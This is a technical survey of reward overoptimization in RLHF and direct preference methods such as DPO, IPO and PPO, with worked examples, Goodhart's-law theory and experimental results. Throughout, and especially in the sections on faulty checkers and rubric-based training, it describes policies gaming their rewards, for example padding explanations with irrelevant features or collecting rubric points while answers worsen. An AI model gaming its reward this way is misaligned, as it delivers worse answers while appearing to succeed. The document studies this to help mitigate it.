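Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on a fixed set of preference pairs. Unlike PPO, GRPO, RLOO and best-of-n, it doesn't sample answers or score them with a reward model. In experiments, answers from DPO-trained policies still get better at first and then worse, much as they do with PPO, so searching a reward model too hard is not the only cause of overoptimization.

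### Turning a policy into a reward

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the method from the tilted policy, which is the best policy for a given reward r and penalty weight λ:

π(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/λ) / Z

RLHF starts from r and searches for π. DPO solves the same equation for r:

r(y) = λ ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + λ ln Z

The first term, λ ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), is the policy's implicit reward. It is positive for answers that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. The second term is infeasible to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt. It therefore cancels in the formula for human choices, which depends only on the difference between two scores.

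Write y_w for the answer that the labeler preferred and y_l for the other one. The policy then predicts the labeler's choice with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), where m = λ [ln(π(y_w)/π₀(y_w)) − ln(π(y_l)/π₀(y_l))].

The margin m is the difference between the two implicit rewards. DPO minimizes the average of −ln P over the preference data. An ordinary reward model uses the same loss, with its scores in place of the implicit rewards, so in DPO one network is both the policy and the reward model.

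The penalty weight λ determines how far a preference moves the policy. Predicting a choice with 73% probability takes a margin of 1. To reach it, training has to multiply the odds of the preferred answer over the other by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, when λ = 0.1, but only by about 2.7 when λ = 1. A small λ therefore lets the policy move far from the base policy, as a weak KL penalty does in RLHF. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, DPO and RLHF with a KL penalty have the same optimum.

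### Reward per nat without a reward model

The implicit reward cannot replace the proxy reward in a measure of efficiency per nat of KL divergence. The implicit reward of an answer y is λ ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), and its average over the policy's own answers is, by definition, λ times the KL divergence. The implicit reward per nat is therefore λ for every policy, whether training made its answers better or worse.

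Researchers instead plot gold reward, or a judge's win rate, against divergence to show how much quality the policy gains per nat of divergence. Overoptimization also needs a slightly different definition for DPO. It is the stage at which further training on the preference pairs still moves the policy away from the base policy but lowers gold reward.

### The 2023 frontier

Rafailov and colleagues first compared DPO with PPO on a small task, in which GPT-2-large continued the openings of movie reviews, aiming for positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward and labeled the better continuation in each training pair. The team did 22 training runs with DPO, PPO and some simpler methods, varying how far the policy could move, and measured true reward and KL divergence every 100 steps.

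DPO had the highest true reward at every divergence, even compared with PPO trained on the classifier's score. That version of PPO had no reward-model errors to exploit, so its lower reward came from poor optimization.

The result is weak evidence about PPO in general. The answers were continuations of movie reviews, and the reward measured one simple attribute. The PPO runs with the true reward used an off-the-shelf implementation and a version the team had tuned, and better algorithms and settings have since appeared. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) attributes DPO's lead to a weak learned reward model, which had trained for only three passes through the data. A weak reward model may be part of the reason, but it cannot explain why PPO also did worse with the true reward.

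The 2023 team also trained larger models to summarize Reddit posts. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. In a separate test on dialogue, DPO's win rate fell slightly late in training. The team asked whether this was overoptimization but did not investigate.

### Three losses, three model sizes

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, took up that question. They compared DPO with two other direct preference methods, IPO (identity preference optimization) and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration). All three use the margin m but penalize it differently:

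| Method | Loss | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | ln(1 + e^(−m)) | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so if a pair appears in the data with only one label, nothing in the loss stops the policy from separating the two answers further. SLiC's loss stops falling at a margin of 1, and IPO's loss rises beyond 1.

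The team trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using seven values of λ for each method. Every run went through the data once. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the policies' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the human-written summaries in the dataset.

For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With a small λ, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter policies reached their highest win rate after training on only a quarter of the data, and their win rates then fell while the divergence kept growing. These policies had not yet seen any pair twice, so the decline did not come from memorizing repeated examples.

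IPO overoptimized least and usually stayed closer to the base policy at the same λ. This fits the argument that DPO does not enforce its KL constraint effectively because its loss keeps falling as the margin grows. But SLiC behaved much like DPO even though its loss stops falling once the margin reaches 1, so DPO's unlimited margins cannot be the whole explanation.

The smallest model overoptimized most. It moved much further from its base policy at the same λ, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. The largest model overoptimized less, and with IPO its win rate declined little or not at all. Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that policy size made little difference when the reward model stayed the same. The results likely differ because a larger DPO policy is also a larger reward model, and larger reward models led to less overoptimization in their experiments.

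With only 256 posts, a measured win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences between individual runs may be noise. The evidence for overoptimization is that the same rise and fall appeared across methods and model sizes. It also appeared with DPO and SLiC on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on Anthropic's dialogues.

The law that Gao and colleagues fitted to PPO also fits these results when win rate replaces gold reward. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in the square root of the divergence, which is the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well. The fit therefore confirms that win rate rises and then falls, but it doesn't show whether DPO's decline follows the PPO law or the best-of-n law.

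### Why training statistics give little warning

A developer who trains with DPO has no proxy reward to monitor, and the available metrics were poor substitutes. Rafailov and colleagues measured how often each policy's implicit reward ranked preference pairs correctly. This accuracy had little or no relation to the win rate for DPO and SLiC. It was weakly related to the win rate for IPO, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The training loss predicted the win rate no better than accuracy did.

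Answer length explained part of what the policies had learned. It predicted implicit reward much better in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, and also better in runs with a tighter KL constraint. The team hypothesizes that a policy relies more on simple features of the data when it has limited capacity or must stay close to the reference model.

Adding a length penalty to the loss did not prevent overoptimization in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, and may have made it worse. A bias in the preference pairs affects a DPO policy directly, whereas a policy has to find a reward model's bias toward length through sampling.

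### What the preference pairs leave open

Rafailov and colleagues explain these declines by arguing that preference pairs do not determine the policy. The loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two answers in each pair, not on how much probability the policy gives to answers absent from the data.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. Labelers compare A with B many times and split evenly, and nobody ever sees C. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy keeps the base policy's ratio of A to B, so all three policies below are optimal:

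| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Less of C | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Mostly C | 5% | 5% | 90% | 0.69 | 1.76 |

If C is nonsense, the last policy is useless, but its loss is as low as that of the other two. Changing λ doesn't alter this, and IPO and SLiC also give all three policies the same loss.

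RLHF has an explicit penalty that separates these cases. If the reward model gives A, B and C the same score, the base policy is the only optimum, and moving to the last policy would incur a penalty of 1.76λ. RLHF can still go wrong if the reward model overrates C, which is also absent from the reward model's training data.

The example treats every probability as independently adjustable. In a language model, the same parameters affect all answers, so where the spare probability goes depends on how the network generalizes. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with a small recurrent network that chose among three actions at each of several steps. After they trained it on a single preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all put substantial probability on sequences absent from the training data. Repeated DPO runs differed in how much probability moved and where it went, as expected if the loss had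 many equally good solutions.

In language models, direct preference methods often make both answers in a pair less likely, including the preferred one, so other answers must become more likely. In the Pythia runs, win rates improved as the preferred answers lost some probability, then fell as those answers lost more.

The same team offers a second, more speculative explanation. One can read a DPO policy as assigning each partial answer a value that depends on the values of all possible next tokens, including tokens that never appear in the data. When λ is small, the partial answer's value is close to that of the best next token, so one overrated token can distort it. If this explanation is right, DPO involves a kind of maximization even though it never samples an answer or queries a reward model.

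Overoptimization does not require a powerful search. It can occur even when a method makes a single pass over fixed data, because the loss does not penalize errors that the data don't cover. This doesn't show that more search is harmless. Testing that would require comparing the same method with and without the additional search.

### Online against offline training

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared offline and online training. They used the IPO loss throughout and changed only the source of the answer pairs. The offline version trained on a fixed dataset. The online version sampled new pairs from the current policy and labeled the winner of each with a proxy preference model, which reads two answers and predicts which is better.

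An 11-billion-parameter preference model served as the gold standard and relabeled four public datasets, which covered summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and chatbot comparisons. The offline policy trained directly on these labels, and the proxy for the online version trained on the same labels, so neither had extra information about preferences. In most runs, the policy and the proxy each had 770 million parameters.

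Both versions improved and then declined as divergence grew. In the Pythia experiments, people had labeled the training pairs but GPT-4 judged the outcome, so disagreement between the two could have caused part of the decline. The offline decline removes that doubt, because the same model labeled the pairs and judged the outcome.

Online training generally did better than offline training at equal divergence, and its peak was higher on all four datasets, though only slightly on two. Comparing methods at equal divergence can be misleading, but the higher peaks do not depend on that comparison. The team also gave offline training an advantage by pooling its results from many settings, while using a single group of settings for online training. More active search against a learned model therefore gave better answers here, as long as training stopped near the peak.

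Tang and colleagues then tested several explanations:

- **Coverage.** They saved every pair from an online run and trained an offline policy on the same pairs in random order. This brought little improvement, except on the chatbot comparisons. In the original order, the same data reproduced the online run.
- **Quality.** They replaced the offline pairs with answers from the final, much better online policies. The offline win rate rose only slightly above that of the starting policy.
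- **Ranking accuracy.** The proxy models ranked pairs more accurately than the offline policies did. But among offline policies, better ranking did not go with better answers.
- **Model size.** Policies with up to 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap, but only slowly.

The best predictor of success was whether the data resembled the policy's current outputs. Offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting policy, and slight shuffling of the online data did not hurt performance.

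This fits the idea that preference pairs don't fully constrain the policy. When an offline policy moves probability to an answer outside its dataset, no later example corrects the move. An online policy soon samples that answer, and the proxy can then rank it below a better one. The preferred answers in the original dataset became less likely in all the experiments, but the drop was largest with offline training.

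### When the learned reward model is poor

Online training has the opposite effect if the proxy ranks new answers badly. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on larger policies, Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. It treated the scores of a 340-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. For the offline data, the team sampled several answers per prompt from the starting policy and paired the highest-scoring answer with a random one.

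They ran online training twice, first with the true judge's scores and then with a reward model trained on the preference pairs. The two online algorithms were RLOO and online RPO, which adjusts the policy until differences in its implicit reward match differences in the supplied scores. The table gives win rates against the starting policy, according to the true judge.

| Training | Source of feedback | 8B model | 70B model |
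|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Fixed pairs labeled by the true judge | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| RLOO | True judge | 77.9% | 78.5% |
| Online RPO | True judge | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| RLOO | Learned reward model | 57.3% | 52.6% |
| Online RPO | Learned reward model | 57.3% | 52.9% |

With the learned reward model, both online algorithms barely improved on the starting policy. The reward model's scores kept rising during training while the true judge's scores fell. DPO used the same preference pairs and did far better.

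The comparison between RLOO and online RPO is direct evidence on whether a better optimizer does more harm. With the true judge, online RPO raised the reward faster than RLOO, and its KL divergence grew more slowly. With the learned reward model, the two algorithms ended with almost the same win rates, so online RPO's greater efficiency did no visible extra harm. However, the 70-billion-parameter results come from single runs, and the paper does not compare the two algorithms' KL divergence under the learned reward model.

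Sun and colleagues blame the quality of the learned reward model, which they trained in a simple way. This could also explain why online training did worse than offline training here but better in Tang and colleagues' experiments. But the two studies also used different policies, datasets and kinds of proxy, so the cause is uncertain.

Many developers use DPO first and online training afterwards, and the first stage may affect the second. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that in reasoning models, a conservative offline stage (DPO with a large λ) amplifies reward hacking once online training begins.

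### Which method learns the better reward?

Shi and colleagues worked out when DPO or RLHF should do better. They first assumed unlimited data and perfect optimization, so that only what each network could represent limited its performance. They measured success by true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
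| **Policy cannot represent the optimum** | RLHF at least as good | Either can be better |

DPO does better than RLHF when the reward model is the limiting factor, because it avoids the errors of a separate model. When the policy is the limiting factor, RLHF does better because it can learn the reward accurately and then optimize for the best policy that the network can represent. DPO instead finds the policy that best predicts the labels, which may not write the best answers. In experiments with GPT-2-large, freezing some layers to limit one network or the other gave results that matched these predictions.

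With limited data, a separate reward model may also learn more from each comparison, because it only has to score finished answers, while a DPO policy has to assign the right probability to each token. That probability depends on the reward of every possible continuation and on how likely the base policy is to write each one, so even a simple reward can be complicated to express as a policy.

For a special task with two-token answers, the team proved that the reward model's error can shrink in proportion to k ln(d)/n, but DPO's only in proportion to d/n, where n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of features and k is the number of features that matter. With 1,000 features of which 50 matter, the first rate is about a third of the second, ignoring constant factors. The proof is less relevant to practice than the example suggests, because the advantage depends on a computationally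 hard method of fitting the reward model. The guarantee for a practical alternative is weaker than DPO's at the sample sizes where the team proved DPO's limit.

A direct test supports the general claim, at least for small models. Researchers trained GPT-2-large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, either as a reward model or with DPO. With fewer comparisons, the separate reward model ranked answers more accurately than DPO's implicit reward.

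In this analysis, RLHF and DPO each end with the best policy for the reward they have learned, at least when the policy network is flexible enough. The difference in answer quality then comes from how accurate the two rewards are, even though only RLHF searches for its policy.

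## When higher proxy reward means worse answers

Whether gold reward falls as proxy reward rises depends on the kind of error the reward model makes, because the model can badly overrate an answer that is still excellent. The argument that better algorithms cause more overoptimization relies on the assumption that the proxy is most wrong about the highest-scoring outputs.

### Noise slows improvement

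Suppose the quality of the base policy's answers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent random error with the same spread. Quality and error then each account for half the variation in scores. An answer that scores 4 has, on average, a quality of 2 and an error of 2. The highest-scoring answers are the most overrated, as the premise claims, but also the best.

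The tilted policy reweights answers by e^(score/λ), which is e^(quality/λ) times e^(error/λ), so it shifts the bell curves for quality and error up by 1/λ each. Gold reward rises at half the proxy's rate and never falls. At K nats, proxy reward has risen by 2√K and gold reward by √K, whereas an accurate reward model would have raised gold reward by √(2K). The gap between proxy and gold reward grows without limit, so a widening gap alone doesn't mean that answers are getting worse.

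This reward model is poor by the usual test, since it puts a quarter of all pairs of answers in the wrong order. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a more general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If error is independent of quality, neither has an unusually fat tail, and quality has no upper limit, then the tilted policy's gold reward grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks.

### Errors outside the training data

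Gold reward can fall when the reward model's errors grow as the policy moves away from the answers used to train the reward model. Let z be the amount of detail in an answer, normally distributed across the base policy's answers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. True quality is z − z²/8, so more detail improves an answer up to z = 4 and makes it worse after that. The reward model gives the score z, which overestimates quality by z²/8. This error is at most half a point for 95% of the base policy's answers, but it reaches 8 points at z = 8.

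At a KL divergence of K nats, the tilted policy raises the average of z to √(2K), so gold reward increases by √(2K) − K/4. This gain has the same form as the law Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n.

| Divergence (nats) | Noisy model: proxy gain | Noisy model: gold gain | Straight-line model: proxy gain | Straight-line model: gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 (peak) |
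| 18 | 8.5 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 32 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 0.0 |

The straight-line model misorders fewer than one in 100 million pairs of the base policy's answers, yet optimizing against it far enough eliminates all the improvement in gold reward. An algorithm that also makes irrelevant changes needs more divergence to reach a proxy gain of 4, but gold reward still peaks at that gain. This fits the finding that best-of-n and PPO follow similar curves when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward.

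*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats overoptimization as a shift of this kind. Its method refits the reward model during training, giving more weight to old comparisons whose answers the current policy is likely to write. Refitting once every several updates was enough to improve clearly on standard methods for summaries and chat. In the straight-line example, a least-squares refit around the current policy's answers gives a slope of 1 − m/4, where m is their average z, so the incentive to add detail disappears when m reaches the peak at z = 4. But only about 3 in 100,000 of the base policy's answers lie beyond that point, so the old data would contain little evidence there.

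*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the latest policy's answers during PPO. On a task where the policy had to decide whether to comply or refuse, this sped up training and improved the true reward.

Kwa and colleagues also think that a link between error and quality explains the fall that Gao and colleagues observed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that, with such a link, maximizing the score can eventually drive average quality down without limit. (Goodhart's law is the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) In the paper's construction, errors average zero and have the same small variance at every level of quality, but extreme errors are more common among worse answers, so the highest scores come increasingly from terrible answers.

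Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) conclude in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that dependence between quality and error does not change the nature of the effect if both have light tails. That cannot hold for every kind of dependence, because gold reward falls in the straight-line example even though both have light tails.

### Heavy tails and the one-in-a-million answer

Scores are heavy-tailed if the share of answers above a score t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at). The square-root ceiling on reward then no longer applies. Kwa and colleagues proved that some policy attains any average reward, however high, at any divergence, however small. To build one, take the answers that score above t and raise their combined probability to c/t. This adds about c or more to average reward and costs roughly

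(c/t) ln[(c/t) / P(score > t)]

nats, which goes to zero as t grows. If errors cause the heavy tail, average quality need not improve at all, because nearly all the policy's answers are still ordinary ones. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

A single rare flaw can have a similar effect. Suppose ordinary answers have accurate scores that follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, but one answer in a million is worthless and scores 1,000 through an error. Raising such answers to 1% of the output has a divergence of

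0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999999) = 0.08 nats

and adds 10 points to average reward. With bell-curve scores alone, the same divergence could buy only 0.4 points. Best-of-10,000 also returns a flawed answer about 1% of the time, but at a divergence of 8.2 nats.

| Policy | Divergence (nats) | Flawed answers | Average proxy reward | Improvement in the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
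| Best-of-10,000 | 8.2 | 1% | 14 | 3.85 |
| Tilted, λ = 108 | 0.08 | 1% | 10 | 0.01 |
| Tilted, λ = 69.5 | 8.2 | 64% | 640 | 0.01 |

Best-of-10,000 greatly improves the other 99% of answers. The tilted policy with the same share of flawed answers leaves the rest almost unchanged, because λ is too large for ordinary differences in score to matter. At 8.2 nats, the tilted policy gives a flawed answer most of the time.

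Best-of-n is nearly optimal when scores follow a bell curve, so a more efficient algorithm could do little additional harm in that case. Here it could do much more, because best-of-n treats a score of 1,000 like any other top score. The KL penalty also becomes hard to set, because lowering λ by about a third raises the share of flawed answers from 1% to 64%. A training algorithm would still have to sample the flaw before it could reinforce it.

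A reward model's average accuracy predicts these dangers poorly. The model with the rare flaw has a mean squared error of about 1, the same as the model with harmless noise, while the straight-line model's is only 0.05. Aminian and colleagues instead use a measure of error that depends on how hard the policy optimizes. It starts at the mean squared error and approaches the largest single squared error as optimization increases without limit. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) likewise argues that performance depends on the proxy's accuracy among high-quality answers, not on its average accuracy.

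Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model were roughly bell-shaped. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The team also searched directly for high-scoring strings, but the ones they found were very improbable. Producing the best one 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise average reward by only 0.03 points.

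This is evidence against a very heavy tail in the 7-billion-parameter model, but not against a rare flaw. A sample of 16,000 answers would miss a flaw that appears in one in a million answers 98% of the time, and the team acknowledges that its search covered only some of the possible strings. Rubric scores between 0 and 1 cannot have heavy tails, but their errors can still grow on unfamiliar answers.

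### Different errors under the same optimizer

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested different errors on a task with an exact true reward. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request, citing the features of the request that determined the decision. There were only 124,416 possible combinations of features, so the team could compute the right explanation for every case. An explanation earned a high true reward if it cited the features that mattered and no others.

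The team trained the model with the same algorithm for 150 steps against an exact checker and several faulty ones. Before training, they measured how often each checker preferred the worse of two explanations, counting ties as half.

| What the checker rewards | Pairs misordered | Checker's final score | Final true reward (0.731 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact true reward | 0% | Same as true reward | 0.871 |
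| Citing enough features to settle the decision | 20.8% | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Citing the right features, with no deduction for extra ones | 13.2% | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Stating the right decision | 50.4% | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The two checkers with the largest falls in true reward both let the model add irrelevant features without penalty, and it learned to do so. In one late example, it cited eight features when only three determined the decision. The checker that scored only the decision ranked the most pairs in the wrong order but reduced true reward less. With that checker, every answer soon earned full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

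Random mistakes in reading the citations weakened the learning signal but did not lead the model to pad its explanations. A checker that confused closely related features did no clear harm. Damage therefore depends on whether the checker overrates something the model can easily do more of, as well as on the misordering rate.

The drops in true reward are small relative to the uncertainty from 96 test cases. But in all ten replication runs with other models and settings, training with the checker that rewarded citing enough features led to lower true reward than exact training. The difference was statistically clear in seven of the runs, though its size varied considerably.

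### How much improvement the preference data can support

A reward model's errors also depend on how many comparisons it has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derived a limit in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They assume that the quality of different answers varies independently along a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt, the gain in gold reward is at most

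σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The K term is the familiar square-root upper bound. The other term arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and provide no information about the rest. Picking the best of N answers gains at most σ√(2 ln N), even with a perfect ranking.

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the data support about 8.7 nats of useful divergence. Another nat would take 2.7 times as many comparisons. This limit applies to every algorithm that learns from the same comparisons. Once a policy reaches it, greater efficiency per nat cannot improve its answers. The formula levels off there and does not predict how far gold reward will fall if optimization continues.

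For the experiment, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward and labeled up to 300,000 comparisons. The team trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized against them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. The highest gold reward grew in line with √(ln M), which explained 97% to 99% of its variation when the labels were noise-free. Best-of-n and the tilted policy gave almost the same results. The fit was slightly worse when noise changed a third of the labels.

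√(ln M) grows by only 40% as the number of comparisons, M, rises from 600 to 300,000. Over this range, a logarithm without the square root fitted the smallest proxy about as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. The number of prompts also rose, from 2 to 1,000, and part of the benefit may come from the greater variety of prompts.

The agreement between the two methods is weak evidence about reinforcement learning. The team didn't train a policy and left that to future work. Both methods only reweight answers sampled from the base policy, and with 8,192 answers per prompt, neither can move more than about 9 nats from it, well short of what PPO or GRPO can reach.

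### Changing the reward or changing the optimizer

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) varied both the reward and the optimizer in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. An answer that exploits a mistake in one reward model usually scores lower with the others. Combining the scores can't remove a bias that all five models learned from their shared data.

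The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward. With best-of-n and 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles improved final gold reward by about 30% over a single reward model, or by about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Taking the ensemble's lowest score or penalizing disagreement among its members prevented any visible overoptimization up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats of KL divergence. Averaging the scores did not prevent it when the labels were noisy.

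The same two ensembles reduced overoptimization under PPO but did not eliminate it, so the choice of optimizer still mattered. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped the remaining decline in gold reward without visibly lowering its final level. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which substantially reduced the final gold reward. PPO runs reached KL divergences of up to about 150 nats, so they had much more opportunity than best-of-n to find mistakes that all five reward models shared.

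Limiting how high the reward can go is another way to change it. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, found that under PPO a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's answers got worse once proxy reward passed about 6. Their method, PAR, replaces the score r with

1 / (1 + e^(−(r − r_ref))),

where r_ref is the score of a reference answer. This is the probability that the reward model assigns to a person preferring the new answer. If r_ref is 0, raising a score from 0 to 2 adds 0.38 to the reward, but raising it from 6 to 8 adds only 0.002. The flawed answer that scores 1,000 would get a reward of 1, barely more than an ordinary answer that scores 6.

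| PPO reward | Win rate after one pass through the data | Win rate at the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

The win rates compare each model with the starting policy, as judged by DeepSeek-V3 and adjusted for answer length. Bounding the reward prevented a complete collapse but did not raise the peak win rate. A developer who stopped ordinary PPO at the right time would have had an equally good model, though finding that point requires a judge more reliable than the reward model. Bounding can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would learn to ignore the size of very large gains and losses if its reward were bounded.

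The effect of PAR depends on the optimizer. PAR keeps scores in the same order, so it would not change which answer best-of-n picks. In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation can magnify the small differences that PAR leaves between high scores. Fu and colleagues report that GRPO did not hack the reward even without PAR, which they attribute to its normalization. However, GRPO's win rate and proxy reward both fell late in training, so the run was no longer optimizing successfully and is weak evidence that GRPO would resist the same errors at a higher proxy reward.

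In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) kept GRPO and its settings fixed and changed only the model that checked answers against a rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the checker. Three frontier models from different companies served as reference judges. At each checkpoint, the team looked at the rubric points the checker had newly credited and measured how many of them all three judges rejected.

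With the weaker checker, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger one, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. Scores on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 with the weaker checker and then lost a quarter of their gain, but kept improving with the stronger one. Increasing the policy's size to 14 or 32 billion parameters hardly changed the result with the weaker checker. The team trained each configuration only once, but the difference between checkers is much larger than the gap of at least 14 percentage points that Yao and colleagues found between RLOO and GRPO. This comparison is rough because the two results use different measures and tasks.

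A stronger checker could not fix flaws in the rubric. On the medical questions, judges using the rubric preferred the policy trained with the stronger checker on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, judges from the same three models preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. Training had made answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should include, and less than 9% to errors or faults it should avoid.

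*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces a similar failure to the way a rubric adds up its points. If a critical safety warning is worth five points and five minor details are worth one each, an answer can make up for a missing warning by including all the details. Policies trained on weighted sums like this covered more of the rubric, but their answers became less appropriate than the untrained model's, according to separate criteria written by physicians. The paper proposes grouping related criteria and giving credit only when an answer meets them together. With the same optimizer, this change made the medical answers more appropriate without reducing their coverage.

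## Better algorithms or more compute

A faster algorithm and a larger compute budget both take a policy further along its training curve. If gold reward falls after a team changes its algorithm, the new algorithm may be worse at avoiding the reward model's errors, or the old one might have caused the same drop with a few hundred more GPU-hours. To tell which explanation is right, the team has to decide what to hold equal when comparing the two algorithms.

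### Three ways to match two runs

Suppose two algorithms optimize the straight-line reward model from the earlier example. At a proxy reward of p, gold reward is p − p²/8, which peaks at 2.0 when p is 4. The slow algorithm gains one point of proxy reward per 100 GPU-hours and stays on the reward-KL frontier. The fast one gains two points per 100 GPU-hours but also makes irrelevant changes, so it reaches the same proxy reward at four times the KL divergence.

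| GPU-hours | Slow: proxy | Slow: nats | Slow: gold | Fast: proxy | Fast: nats | Fast: gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 32 | 2.0 (peak) |
| 400 | 4 | 8 | 2.0 (peak) | 8 | 128 | 0.0 |
| 800 | 8 | 32 | 0.0 | – | – | – |

After 400 GPU-hours each, the slow algorithm is at its best, while the fast one has lost all its gains. At a divergence of 32 nats, the fast algorithm is at its best and the slow one is back at zero. The two perform equally well at any given proxy reward.

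Comparing algorithms at equal compute shows what happens when a team swaps the algorithm but keeps its old schedule. Comparing them at equal divergence measures efficiency per nat. Only a comparison at equal proxy reward shows whether one algorithm finds worse answers than another on the way to the same score. The ranking of GRPO, DAPO and RLOO by Yao and colleagues mostly shows the effect of swapping algorithms while keeping the same schedule.

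Comparing two algorithms at the same proxy reward works only for scores that both reach. If the slow algorithm leveled off at a proxy reward of 3, it would never do any harm, and the fast algorithm's ability to reach higher scores would matter even though their curves were identical up to 3.

### Best-of-4, ten times over

Training can reach much further than sampling because each round starts from an improved policy. Best-of-4 changes the share of answers below rank u from u to u⁴. If a model learns to imitate best-of-4 perfectly, taking the best of four of its own answers changes the share to (u⁴)⁴ = u¹⁶, the same as best-of-16 from the base policy. Ten such rounds are equivalent to best-of-4¹⁰, or best-of-1,048,576, which is at most 12.9 nats from the base policy according to the upper bound from Beirami and colleagues.

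Each round takes four samples per prompt, or 40 per prompt over the whole run. Direct sampling would take more than a million samples for each answer.

In *BOND* (2024), Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a training method on this identity. In a summarization test, models trained just once to imitate best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 stopped improving, sooner for smaller n. Models that repeatedly imitated best-of-2 or best-of-4 kept improving. Both kinds produced answers of essentially the same rank at a given divergence, so repetition let models improve further but didn't change how much they improved per nat of divergence.

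On a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, a practical version that repeats best-of-2 also earned more reward than RLOO at the same divergence, whichever of four penalty strengths RLOO used. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that their method resists reward hacking better because it uses only the rank of each answer. But repeated selection still converges on the top-ranked answer, so using ranks can delay an exploit without preventing it.

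Suppose the top-ranked answer is worthless and the base policy gives it once in a million times. Under perfect imitation, its share of the output roughly quadruples in each round:

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Share of the worthless answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.1% |
| 7 | 1.6% |
| 8 | 6% |
| 9 | 23% |
| 10 | 65% |

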